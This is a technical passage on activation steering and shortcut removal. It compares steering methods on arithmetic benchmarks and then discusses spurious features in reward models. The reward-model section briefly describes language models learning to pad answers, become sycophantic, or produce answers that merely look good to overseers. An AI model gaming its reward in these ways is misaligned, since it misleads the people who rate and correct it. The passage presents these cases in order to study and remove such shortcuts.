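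Most steering methods add the vector at every token, including those the model generates. Bao and colleagues found that adding it at a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt is enough, since later tokens draw on what the model computed for the prompt. Doing so also harms the model's other abilities far less. The next table shows accuracy on tinyGSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, while the model is steered towards an unrelated concept.

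| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Trained vector, all tokens | 5.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Trained vector, four prompt tokens | 50.3 | 66.8 | 79.2 |

*Accuracy, in per cent.*

Steering at every token almost eliminated the models' ability to do arithmetic. Steering only the prompt avoided most of that loss, but accuracy still fell by 18 to 29 points, so "without sacrifice" is too strong a claim. On tinyMMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 59.2% with prompt-only steering and to 39.2% with steering at every token.

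Some of this loss is due to the task, because bringing the Golden Gate Bridge into an arithmetic problem is distracting by any method. Prompting also lowered Gemma-2-2B's score by 18 points. Removing a shortcut need not conflict with the task in this way and might do less damage, but that would need to be measured. Worst-group accuracy on the target task would not reveal a loss of arithmetic ability.

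On the arithmetic problems, where prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens, prompt-only vectors were worse than all-token vectors at getting both Gemma models to express the concept (0.39 against 0.70 on the smaller one, by AxBench's overall score). They were better on Qwen (1.08 against 0.90), but plain prompting beat both kinds of vector on all three models. When the user's instructions told the model to avoid the concept, prompting was the easiest method to defeat. All-token vectors were the hardest to defeat, but they also did the most damage.

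### Shortcuts in reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model further. The reward model typically learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If people usually mark the longer answer as better, length becomes a spurious feature, and a language model trained on the scores may learn to pad its answers.

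A reward model usually ends in a linear layer with a single output, so both families of remedy are practical again. Write the score as w · x. Training on a pair in which people preferred answer 1 to answer 2 then minimises

log(1 + exp(−w · (x₁ − x₂)))

One can refit w on pairs in which the longer answer wins half the time, which is last-layer retraining with balanced groups, or remove the direction along which activations vary with length. Removing the direction could do the same kind of damage that concept removal did to bird classification, because longer answers are sometimes better, for example when they include a necessary step.

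SHIFT could help find shortcuts that nobody has thought to label. The Alignment Forum post proposes finding the directions with the greatest effect on a reward model's scores and switching off the irrelevant ones, for example to make the resulting language model less sycophantic. Its author had not seen anyone try this.

Length is the easier case, since anyone can count words and collect pairs in which the shorter answer is better. Marks and colleagues were more concerned about training data in which the overseer's approval of an answer predicts the label as well as the answer's quality does. If people cannot tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, they cannot label the exceptions that rebalancing and DFR need. SHIFT does not need these labels, but someone must still judge, from the texts that activate a direction, whether it represents quality or only the appearance of quality.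 This is much harder than recognising a direction for female pronouns.
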